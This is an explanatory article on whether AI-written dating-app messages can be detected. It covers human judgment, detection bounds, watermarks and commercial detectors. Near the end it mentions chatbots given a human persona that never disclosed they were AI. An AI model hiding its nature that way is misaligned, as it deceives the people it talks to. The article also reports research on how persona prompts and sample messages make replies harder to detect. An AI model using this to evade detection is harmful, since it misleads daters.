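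Mr Wong, a 36-year-old in Singapore, used ChatGPT to polish his messages to a woman he had met on Tinder, who is now his girlfriend. He told CNA that she hadn't suspected anything on their first date, and he withheld his full name because she still doesn't know. Such cases rarely become news stories, since the match doesn't know AI was used and the user has a reason to keep quiet. In Norton's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a survey in 14 countries, 64% of online daters said it would bother them to find out that a match had used AI for pictures or profile prompts.

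Confirmed cases are a badly skewed sample of AI-written chats, because a chat is usually confirmed only if the match noticed something, challenged the user and got an honest answer. These cases tend to involve users who pasted whole paragraphs, formatting included, and to leave out people like Mr Wong, who kept his own message and added a little polish. They therefore can't show how often matches recognise AI-written messages.

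Collections of confirmed cases also leave out wrong suspicions. A man who wrote his own messages can only deny using AI, and since a liar would deny it too, his denial can't prove the suspicion wrong. An admission can prove a suspicion right, so these collections will make matches look like excellent judges.

Even a complete record of suspicions wouldn't show how many AI chats people notice. For example, two groups of matches might each have 1,000 chats, 200 of them AI-written, and someone might later learn whether each suspicion was correct.

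| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written chats they suspect | 20 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Human-written chats they suspect | 5 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of suspicions that are right | 20 of 25 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of AI-written chats noticed | 10% | 80% |

In both groups, four in five suspicions are right, but the first group misses 180 of its 200 AI-written chats and the second misses only 40. The share of suspicions that prove right doesn't show this difference because it doesn't count the missed chats.

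Asking people who use AI to write their messages would bring in some of the missing chats, but they don't know what their matches noticed. According to Newser, a 25-year-old British man in The Guardian's report, who admits to chatfishing a great deal, thinks the "golden age" of letting AI do all one's messaging is over. He may be right that matches have become more alert, but when one stops replying, he can't tell whether she recognised the AI, met someone else or lost interest. To measure what matches notice, researchers have to start with chats they know a model wrote and question every match, including those who never complained. The week-long WhatsApp experiment did this, but with 22 people who weren't looking for a date.

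## Why short messages carry little evidence of who wrote them

Reading a message closely can't give a match more evidence than the message contains. Either a person or a language model might write "sounds good, see you at 8", and nothing in the wording shows which one did. Detection software has the same limit, and fairly simple mathematics shows how severe it is.

### Comparing two probabilities

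A language model writes one *token* at a time. Tokens are roughly words, but a model may split a rarer word such as "preposterous" into three tokens (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually 30,000 to 250,000 of them, and then picks one, normally with some randomness. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a message gives the probability that the model would write that message.

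An ideal detector would compare the probability that a model would write a message with the probability that a person would write the same message at the same point in the chat. As an invented example, suppose a model answers a plan to meet with exactly "sounds good, see you at 8" 12 times in 10,000, and people do so 10 times in 10,000. The message is then 1.2 times as likely to come from a model. If the match previously thought there was a 20% chance that she was chatting with a model, she should now think 23%. A message that was 20 times as likely to come from a model would raise her estimate from 20% to 83%, but few messages about when to meet are such strong evidence.

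Nobody can build this ideal detector for dating messages, because there is no list of probabilities for what people write. Real detectors estimate those probabilities from samples. The ideal is still useful because a standard theorem in statistics shows that no other method can beat it, so any limit on its accuracy also applies to every real detector and human reader.

### The best any detector could do

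The limit depends on how much the two kinds of writing overlap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there were only three kinds of reply on a dating app.

| Kind of reply | Share of people's replies | Share of a model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Short confirmation | 50% | 45% |
| Joke | 30% | 25% |
| Long reply ending in a question | 20% | 30% |

The *total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the two sources' shares for any group of messages. Here the shares differ most for long replies, 30% against 20%, so TV is 0.1. TV ranges from 0, when people and the model write every message equally often, to 1, when they never write the same message.

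The share of a model's messages that a detector catches can exceed the share of human messages it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of messages. If that distance is 0.1, flagging every long reply could, for example, catch 30% of the model's messages and wrongly flag 20% of people's. A match who wanted to be wrong about only 1% of human messages could catch at most 11% of the model's.

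Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on a detector's overall performance. They measure performance by AUROC, the same area under the curve that Kleinberg and colleagues used for human readers, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, no detector can exceed 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Even the best detector may fall short of these limits. For the three kinds of reply in the table, it would reach only about 0.56.

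Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a detector can catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the two kinds of text differ greatly, with a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

No one has published an estimate of the total variation distance (TV) between people's dating messages and a chatbot's. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV falls as models improve, which would make detection steadily harder. Their evidence comes from small artificial datasets and from GPT-2, whose larger versions wrote text closer to human web pages. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which discards most of a text's content.

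That trend may not hold for chatbots. Companies train them further on predictions of which answers people will prefer, which can give them a recognisable style that a model trained only to imitate web pages wouldn't have. A persona prompt can hide much of that style, so TV probably depends on the user's instructions as well as on the model. TV is also probably smaller for "see you at 8" than for a reply to bad news.

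### Adding up weak evidence

A match can read many messages over a week, so the limit on what one message can show doesn't apply to the whole conversation. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, against the claim that detection is impossible. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. A single post might provide almost no evidence, but an investigator can collect hundreds. If the posts are independent and the two sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow.

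A majority vote over many messages can be much more accurate than a test of one message. Suppose a test correctly classifies 55% of human messages and 55% of AI-written ones, which is the best possible average when TV is 0.1. If someone runs the test on every message and calls the chat AI-written when it flags more than half of them, the verdict is right about 57% of the time with three independent messages, 69% with 25, and 84% with 101.

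The number of messages needed grows roughly with 1/TV². If a better prompt halved TV from 0.1 to 0.05, the match would need about four times as many messages for the same accuracy, or about a month of chat instead of a week.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, with models up to Llama 2. A simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two passages from the same source instead of one. If the detector's scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage should have raised the figure to only about 0.81, so something else in the set-up may have helped. Existing detectors also improved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on longer texts. These results convincingly show that more text helps, but a few lines about where to get a drink contain far less evidence than a Wikipedia paragraph.

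Even 84% accuracy would lead to many false accusations. In the earlier example of 100 chats, 20 of them AI-written, the majority vote over 101 messages would catch about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag 12 or 13 of the other 80. More than four in ten of the flagged chats would therefore be written by humans.

### Why a real chat contains less than the sum

If two people exchange a hundred messages in a week, the match wrote about half of them herself, so only the other half are evidence of who she is chatting with. With 51 messages from the other side, a majority vote of her guesses about each one would be right about 76% of the time, instead of 84% with all hundred.

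That figure still assumes that the test's errors are independent, so that misclassifying one message doesn't make it more likely to misclassify the next. This assumption fails when the messages come from one person. If a man writes in careful full sentences and the test misclassifies his first message as a chatbot's, it will probably misclassify his later ones too. In the extreme case, where the test classifies everything he writes the same way, fifty messages provide no more evidence than one.

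For cases in between, statisticians have a rule of thumb that if the test's results on any two of his messages have a correlation of ρ, *n* messages provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, his 51 messages are equivalent to eight or nine independent ones, and the majority vote is right only about 62% of the time. A longer chat hardly helps, because at that correlation no number of messages provides more evidence than ten independent ones.

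Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts, where detection takes more samples but remains possible. The extension divides the text into independent topics. A dating chat also moves between topics, but the writer's habits carry over from one to the next, so the topics are not fully independent.

Dependence between messages can sometimes help a match, though. Suppose every reply repeats what she said, approves of it and ends with a question. Many people might send one such message, but very few would send fifty. The pattern is visible only across the chat, so a method that judges each message separately misses it. The TV between whole chats is never smaller than the TV between single messages, and it may be much larger. This might partly explain why the WhatsApp participants could identify the machine so well after seven days, once they knew there was one.

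The user weakens such patterns when he picks among the model's suggestions or cuts them. The resulting messages are a third kind of text, distinct from the two sources in the calculation, and may be closer to his own writing than the model's unedited output would be.

He may also write most messages himself and use a model only for the important ones. Suppose a model wrote ten of his 51 messages. Using the same 55% test, and again assuming independence, the majority vote would flag this chat about 33% of the time, compared with about 24% for a chat he had written entirely himself. The vote would hardly distinguish the two chats, even though the model's ten messages might include everything that made her like him.

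The majority vote isn't designed to find ten messages, and another method might do better. But a more basic problem is that "did a human or a model write this?" has no yes-or-no answer for a mixed chat. A detector that returned "20% AI" would be correct about this chat, and equally correct about one in which a man had a model write all the messages about times and places but wrote everything personal himself.

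### How a watermark adds evidence

A model's developer can increase TV on purpose by adding a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that someone with the right key can test for. Sadasivan and colleagues note that their bound can be close to 1 for watermarked text, because a person writing normally would be very unlikely to produce the pattern.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known watermarking method. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the model becomes a little more likely to write "overcast". The sorting looks random and changes as the text goes on, so "grey" may be green and "overcast"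 red in another sentence.

To test a text, someone with the key recreates the lists at each position and counts the green tokens. They don't need the model itself. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the score as

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number that are green, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so *z* is the excess measured in units of that size.

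Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.5) and the model picks green tokens 75% of the time. A 20-token message would then have 15 green tokens, compared with 10 expected by chance, which gives a *z* of 2.2. A 200-token text would have 150, compared with 100 by chance, which gives a *z* of 7.1. The share of green tokens is the same, but the longer text is far stronger evidence.

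An unmarked 20-token message would have at least 15 green tokens about 2% of the time, so anyone who tested 50 short human messages would expect one false alarm. The usual table for converting *z* into a probability gives 1.3%, which is too low because the table assumes a large sample. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also points out this assumption. For 200 tokens, the chance of at least 150 green ones is less than one in a trillion. That figure is only approximate, since *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that the scores of real unmarked text don't quite follow the textbook curve, but the true chance could be many times higher and still be very small.

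"Sounds good, see you at 8" has only about seven tokens. Even if all seven were on the watermark's "green" list, which contains half the vocabulary, a human message of that length would be all green by chance once in 128 times. The watermark also works only where the model has a choice of words, and if the two people have agreed to meet at eight, the last token can hardly be anything else.

Developers can make a watermark stronger in short texts by favouring green tokens more heavily, but this can distort the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average *z* above 5 with as few as 35 tokens, using a method that compares several possible continuations before choosing one. Chang and Bergen note that developers often avoid this method because it takes so much computing.

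Someone with the key could also test a week of messages together. Fifty messages of 15 tokens make 750 tokens. If a model wrote them all and matched the secret lists at the rate above, *z* would be nearly 14. If it wrote a fifth of them, *z* would be 2.7. A watermark test therefore works much better on a long chat than a test of style does, and a careful human writer has no reason to match the lists more often than a sloppy one. The test is still weak when the model wrote only a few of the messages.

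### Which models carry one, and who can test for it

Text watermarks were rare until recently. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed Google as the only one of seven leading developers to have released one. The European Union's AI Act changed this by requiring providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine from 2 August 2026.

Google has used a method called SynthID to watermark Gemini's text since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026). Anyone can use Google's online SynthID Detector, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes it as a tool for images, video and audio, and doesn't mention text.

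Anthropic uses a version of the same method for Claude. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the key and the preceding words determine choices that would otherwise be random, rather than favouring a list of words. Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August carry the watermark worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), and Anthropic is adding it to older models.

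A dating message may be too short for watermark detection. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* reports that Anthropic's watermark is for texts of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Anthropic gives no threshold but acknowledges that detection doesn't work well on small samples. It isn't clear whether pooling a week of short replies would solve this.

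A match can't test a message for Claude's watermark. The AI researcher Mustafa Ocal says in FIU News' *Will Claude's new AI "watermark" keep us all honest?* that only a few organisations have access to Anthropic's scanner, including police, regulators, news organisations and fact-checkers. In November 2026, Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* still described a watermark that most people couldn't check.

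OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. The rollout starts with ChatGPT in the EU over the following weeks, and developers elsewhere have to turn the watermark on themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026). So a man in Chicago who pastes his replies from ChatGPT sends unmarked text. At first, only approved researchers and expert groups can use the detector.

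In some of OpenAI's tests, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false positive rate of 1%. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports that the passages were about psychology, so they probably offered more choice of words than a chat about dinner. If the 80% figure applied to the example of 100 chats, the detector would catch 16 of the 20 AI-written ones and wrongly flag about one of the other 80. A positive result would be credible, but a negative one would mean little because the user might have used another company's model or sent messages too short to test.

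### What a positive result would mean

A watermark can at most show that a model chose many of the words. Anthropic states that its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the user's, and there may be too few changes to detect the watermark. But a translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chose every word.

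This could badly mislead a match. A man who writes his own messages in Portuguese and has Claude translate them would test positive, although all the jokes and questions were his. Another man might ask Claude what his match meant, what she wants to hear and what he should tell her, then put the advice in his own words and test negative. On Wang and Luppi's account of the covert triad, the second man has brought a third party into the conversation, while the first has arguably only used an instrument.

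A match can learn even less from text alone about whether a person is present. If the model and its instructions are the same, the total variation distance between replies that a user pastes unread and replies that an agent sends is 0, so no detector could do better than guessing, however long the chat went on. With a perfect detector and the right watermark key, she could learn at most that a model probably chose the words, not whether anyone had read her messages.

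## How detection software performs on short messages

Nikita Kokal, from Burlington, Ontario, matched on a dating app with a man who sent her a question that read "like a robot had sent it". She asked whether he had used AI to write it, and he said no, but his answer seemed emotionless too, so she ran the whole thing through an online ChatGPT checker. By her account in Castanet's *Is this man for real?*, the checker labelled it AI-written "with 80 per cent confidence".

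A man whose messages are flagged by an AI checker may have lied to his match, or he may just write stiffly. The percentage alone doesn't settle the question, because its meaning depends on the checker.

### What "80 per cent confidence" could mean

The article doesn't name the checker, and detectors use such numbers in different ways. Pangram, a commercial detector, scores a text from 0 to 1 for how much AI assistance it shows. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) classifies scores of 0.75 and above as AI, scores up to 0.25 as human, and those in between as light or moderate assistance. These scores aren't probabilities, so 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that AI wrote the text.

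The same score can also mean different things on different detectors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found the cut-off for each detector that best separated human restaurant reviews from AI-written ones. It was about 0.002 for Pangram, 0.33 for Originality.ai, 0.95 for GPTZero and 0.99 for the open-source detector RoBERTa. With those cut-offs, a score of 0.8 would count as AI on Pangram or Originality.ai and as human on GPTZero or RoBERTa.

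Kokal presumably took the number to mean a four-in-five chance that AI wrote the message. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that people often read detector scores as degrees of certainty and that this can mislead them. Even with a well-tested checker, that reading would be correct only for a particular mix of texts. Suppose its makers tested it on equal numbers of human and AI texts, and four in five of the texts with this score were AI-written. The score would then be four times as common among AI texts as among human ones. On an app where models write 20% of the messages, a message with this score would have a 50% chance of being AI-written. If models write 5%, the chance would be 17%.

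Kokal had reasons to suspect this man, so she could fairly start by assuming that his messages were more likely than the app's average to be machine-written. But the checker may have responded to the same stiff wording she had noticed, in which case its result added little to what she already knew.

### How much text a detector needs

Leading detectors have minimum lengths that most dating messages don't reach. Turnitin suggests at least 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Originality.ai requires at least 100 words on its website, according to its help page *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*. Pangram's minimum was 75 words when Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) released *Pangram 3.1* in January. The company lowered it to 50 in the next version because it had become more confident about social media posts of that length.

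The compliment about playlists that made Breeanna Dobson suspicious was 12 words long. A match would need five messages of that length to reach Pangram's minimum, nine to reach Originality.ai's and 25 to reach Turnitin's. A match could paste several messages together, but these detectors are not meant for a string of answers to different questions. Masrour and colleagues recommend Pangram for long-form writing in complete sentences, and *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) advises against checking single-sentence responses.

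In *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, Masrour (2025) explains the detector's limit using the word "delve", which is nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing in Pangram's data. He wrote "opportunity to delve into this", and ChatGPT wrote "a chance to delve into the". Pangram classified both passages correctly when it had the surrounding sentences, but the two phrases alone aren't enough to tell which one a person wrote.

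People can still get a percentage for a text shorter than a detector's stated minimum. Originality.ai sets no minimum for developers who connect their own software to its detector, and only warns that accuracy falls for texts under 100 words. A website built this way could score a single line without passing on the warning.

Early detectors did badly even on longer texts. OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023 and warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters (roughly 150 to 200 words). In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July for low accuracy. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on answers to open-ended survey questions. They called the detectors "completely unusable", while human readers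 were right 76% of the time.

### What happens as texts get shorter

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how text length affects detection. They took passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, had two small open models write comparable ones, and ran three freely available detectors on the passages at lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. For each length, they set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of human passages. The table shows how many of the AI passages were caught by the log-likelihood detector, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and by Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models.

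| Length of passage | Caught by Binoculars | Caught by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11% | 4% |
| 20 tokens | 13% | 5% |
| 50 tokens | 22% | 10% |
| 100 tokens | 29% | 21% |
| 200 tokens | 59% | 36% |

The log-likelihood detector was useless on ten-token passages, flagging 4.8% of human ones and only 3.7% of AI ones. Ten tokens is roughly a few words longer than "sounds good, see you at 8".

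A match who uses a checker doesn't get a threshold set for the length of her message, and this can make the results much worse. These detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text, and an average of ten tokens varies much more than an average of 200. More human texts therefore cross the threshold by chance. If human texts have the same average score at every length, Janga and Zhan show that the false positive rate at a length of *n* tokens is

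1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*<sub>0</sub>))

Here *n*<sub>0</sub> is the text length used to set the threshold, *z* is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average human score at that length, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. For a 5% false positive rate, *z* is 1.645. If the threshold was set for 200 tokens, it lies only 0.37 standard deviations above the average at 10 tokens, which gives a false positive rate of 36%. When Janga and Zhan tested this with Binoculars, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the ten-token human passages.

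By contrast, the log-likelihood detector flagged only 1% of them. Short human texts have a lower average score on that detector, so a threshold suited to long texts is too strict for short ones, and the detector misses more AI writing. A match who doesn't know how her detector works can't tell which of these problems it has.

Janga and Zhan propose that detectors should withhold a verdict at any text length where they catch too few AI texts. If detectors had to catch at least 80% of AI texts, none of the three in the study would have given a verdict on any passage. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual only on a detector's result for a short text.

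### Training on short messages

All three detectors in that study work without training on examples of human and AI text. Detectors trained on short messages can do much better at classifying them. For *MultiSocial* (2024), Macko, Kopal and colleagues collected about 58,000 human texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, and had seven language models produce a version of each. The best existing detector scored an AUROC of 0.76 and the worst scored 0.35, while guessing scores 0.5. After training on part of the collection, the best detector scored 0.98 on the rest.

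The models made their versions by paraphrasing each human text three times, so the result is most relevant to a dater who has a model reword his drafts. It is encouraging for detection because one might expect such texts to be especially hard to detect. But the trained detectors were tested on the same seven models and the same kinds of messages they were trained on.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies. When the models had a description of the user's personality and interests, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time.

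That description barely made the replies harder to detect, and sometimes made them easier to detect. This is surprising because a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing tests. The models and prompts were different, but the contrast suggests that what persuades a human judge may not affect software. Adding ten of the user's own replies made the model's replies harder to detect than the description did, as did adding relevant posts he had written. With these additions, detection accuracy against the most human-like models fell to between 75% and 85%. When the researchers had each model write 20 replies and used software to choose the most human-looking one, accuracy typically fell by another five to ten percentage points.

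A dater can paste ten of his old messages into the model as easily as he can describe himself to it. He also gives it the conversation whenever he asks for a reply, and *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that giving it this context makes messages harder to detect. That study used messages from Reddit and Telegram, and its detectors, too, were more accurate on longer ones.

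Pagan and colleagues found that emotional tone was one of the most persistent differences between the models' replies and people's. Their Reddit data came from a politics forum, where people are often rude and models usually aren't. Two people flirting are rarely that rude, so a detector might lose one of its best clues. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Many detectors learn the style of a particular collection of texts, and their accuracy on it is a poor guide to their accuracy on other texts.

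### The best results for detectors

Jabarian and Imas, who declare no financial interest in any detector, give the strongest evidence that software can recognise short AI texts. They matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with passages by GPT-4.1, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words.

Pangram caught roughly 98% of these short AI passages and wrongly flagged about 1% of the human ones. It flagged none of the human-written blog and news excerpts, 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews. It caught at least 93% of the AI passages from each model in every category except news, which seems to have had only nine passages per model.

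Accuracy varied widely between detectors. GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of human-written passages, but it missed 12% of Claude Opus 4's short Amazon reviews and 20% of Gemini's short restaurant reviews. Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short. The open-source RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged between 29% and 49% of human-written passages. Someone who searches for "ChatGPT checker" could end up using any of these detectors or a less accurate one.

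Pangram's result is strong evidence that some passages under 50 words can be classified. It probably overstates the software's accuracy somewhat, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-offs that worked best on their own passages, separately for each kind of text. The models were also asked only to cover the same content as the human passage, not to imitate a particular person. Many dating messages have fewer than ten words, whereas even a 40-word review has several sentences on one subject.

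Tests of newer versions confirm that the best detectors rarely mislabel longer human texts. Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught at least 99% of passages that current models wrote from a basic prompt. When the models were given five samples of an author's writing to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports no false positives for Pangram 4.1 on whole documents and a sensitivity of 96.7%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, but caught only 71% of AI texts in languages other than English.

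Applying these figures to a chat would be a mistake, because a detector's accuracy can vary with the length of the text. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on scientific writing, found that Pangram 4's sensitivity depends heavily on length. GPTZero claims that its latest version wrongly flags fewer than 0.03% of human texts overall, but only 0.002% of those over 300 words, so its false alarms must come disproportionately from shorter texts.

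Light AI editing is also hard to detect. SnapJudge compared six detectors on texts that AI had polished very slightly, and none flagged more than 8% of them. That is arguably the right outcome, because nearly all the words were still the writer's own. But a "human" verdict doesn't prove that the writer used no AI, which matters to a match who objects to any use of it.

A detector's accuracy can also change when a company releases a new language model. In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that its software had recently been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released an update to correct this.

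### Writers whom detectors wrongly accuse

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors labeled more than half of these essays AI-generated but were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged almost 98% of the TOEFL essays.

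Many detectors at the time looked for *low perplexity*, meaning that a language model can easily predict the next word. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences, which are also predictable. Liang and colleagues confirmed this by having ChatGPT change only the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made them sound more native, and more of the American essays after it simplified them.

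On a dating app, detectors that treat simple wording as a sign of AI could flag a man who wrote in his own plain English and miss one who had ChatGPT improve his vocabulary.

Some later detectors seem to have largely corrected the problem for essays. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flags none of the 91 essays from Liang's study, but they caution that a company can easily train its detector on a published test, so this result alone is weak evidence. But Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 comparison of 13 detectors on more than 135,000 pairs of documents, in which false positive rates on human text still ranged from 0% to 100%.

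Detectors may still wrongly flag non-native writers more often in short texts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin reported after Liang's study appeared that its detector wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native ones, but only in texts under 300 words. Dating messages are all shorter than that. Janga and Zhan didn't test non-native writers, but they found that a single threshold can produce very different error rates for two kinds of writing. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

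*Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that non-native writers' high detector scores may reflect their subject, their field's conventions or their personal habits as well as their command of English. People and detectors may also mistake autistic writers' style for AI, but so far the evidence is anecdotal.

### How often a flag is right

What a detector's flag is worth depends on the base rate, just as a human judge's suspicion does. If *b* is the share of messages that are AI-written, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

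*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table works this out for two invented detectors and two real results on short texts.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags that are right if 20% of messages are AI-written | Flags that are right if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, less careful | 80% | 10% | 67% | 30% |
| Invented, more careful | 80% | 2% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangram, under 50 words | about 98% | about 1% | 96% | 84% |
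| Binoculars, 10 tokens | 11% | 6% | 31% | 9% |

Reducing false positives improves the accuracy of a detector's flags much more than catching every AI message does. If one message in five is AI-written, a detector that catches 80% of AI messages and wrongly flags 10% of human ones will be right in 67% of its flags. Catching every AI message would raise that share only to 71%. Cutting the false positive rate to 2% instead would raise it to 91%.

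A "human" verdict can also be very weak evidence. If 20% of messages are AI-written, a message that the more careful detector doesn't flag still has about a 5% chance of being AI-written. For a ten-token message that Binoculars doesn't flag, the chance is 19%.

These figures apply to one check of one message. A suspicious match may check every message she gets and remember only the one flagged as AI. With a false positive rate of 2% and independent errors, a man who wrote all 50 of his messages himself would have a 64% chance of having at least one flagged as AI. She would do better to decide beforehand which messages to check, and to count the ones labeled human too.

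### What a wrong accusation costs

A man who wrote his own messages has no good way to prove it. A liar would also deny using AI, and the detector's percentage score makes the man look both dull and dishonest. The accusation must be especially galling for someone who worked hard on a message in his second language.

The match also loses if she ends a chat with a man who was paying attention to her and replaces him with someone whose chatbot is better at sounding casual. Kokal told Castanet that she is now drawn to people who write in lowercase with odd punctuation, but a user can get both by asking a chatbot for them.

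Emi argues that when a teacher is checking students' work, a false positive is far worse than a missed AI text. The difference is smaller in dating, because a match is free to stop replying to a stranger for any reason or none. If she fails to spot a chatbot, she may waste weeks of attention or, if it belongs to a scammer, lose her savings. A weak result may therefore justify being careful with money or private details, but not calling someone a liar.

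Checking a message also has a privacy drawback, whatever the result. The match has to give a private message to the company that runs the checker, probably without asking the person who wrote it. She could make a similar objection to a user pasting her messages into ChatGPT.

### What a platform could do with whole accounts

A dating platform has far more messages to analyze than a match, who has only one chat. Results from Macko and colleagues suggest that training a detector on the platform's own messages would help a great deal. The platform could use chats from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human examples and have current models reply to the same messages for comparison. Testing the detector on other old chats would show how often it wrongly flags the platform's users, including those who write in a second language.

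The platform could also compare a user's new messages with their old ones, if the user joined long enough ago. If a man has always written in careful, simple sentences, his style is no reason to suspect him. A sudden switch to witty paragraphs with all 15 of his matches would be better evidence than any one message, though it could have an innocent explanation, such as a translation app.

A detector that mistakes one user's writing style for AI would make the same mistake in all his chats, and a dating platform would be checking many users. Suppose it has a million accounts and 5% of them use AI for most of their messages. A detector with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate would correctly flag 40,000 accounts and wrongly flag 19,000. If the platform could cut the false positive rate to 0.1% without losing sensitivity, it would wrongly flag 950.

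Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation should first decide how many false accusations it will accept, then choose the detector that catches the most AI text within that limit. A dating platform could do this and withhold a verdict on accounts with too little text. But it would have to scan all its users' private conversations to find the 5%, and some users might object to the scanning more than to receiving an occasional line written by ChatGPT.

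## What a match can do: asking, testing, calling, meeting

A match who wonders whether a man is using a language model to chat with her can ask him, set him a small test in the chat, phone him, video call him or meet him. Each option takes more effort than the one before, and she learns something different from each. A phone call, for instance, shows that there is a person who can answer, but not who wrote the earlier messages.

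### Asking him

Asking a man whether he uses AI takes one message. It is also the only check that could answer every question at once, since he knows whether the photos are his, whether he reads his match's messages and where his jokes come from. According to Castanet, Nikita Kokal, the Ontario dater who ran a man's messages through a ChatGPT checker, sometimes matches with someone solely to ask whether he used AI on his profile.

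An admission is strong evidence, because hardly anyone confesses to using a chatbot when he hasn't. The strength of a denial as evidence depends on how willing users are to confess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 men in 100 have a model write their messages, and that the other 80 truthfully say they don't. If half of the 20 would admit it, 10 of the 90 men who say no are lying, and a denial lowers a woman's estimate that her match uses a model from 20% to 11%. If just two of the 20 would admit it, a denial lowers her estimate only to 18%.

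Men in several of the press cases admitted using AI, but those cases are too skewed a sample to show what users usually say. Honesty can also drive a match away. VICE's *What Is ‘Chatfishing’?* recounts that the man with the AI-made photos of Mykonos told his date the truth when she asked, and she left shortly afterwards. In an automated chat, a denial may be worthless as evidence, since the models that Gressel and colleagues gave a human persona never disclosed what they were.

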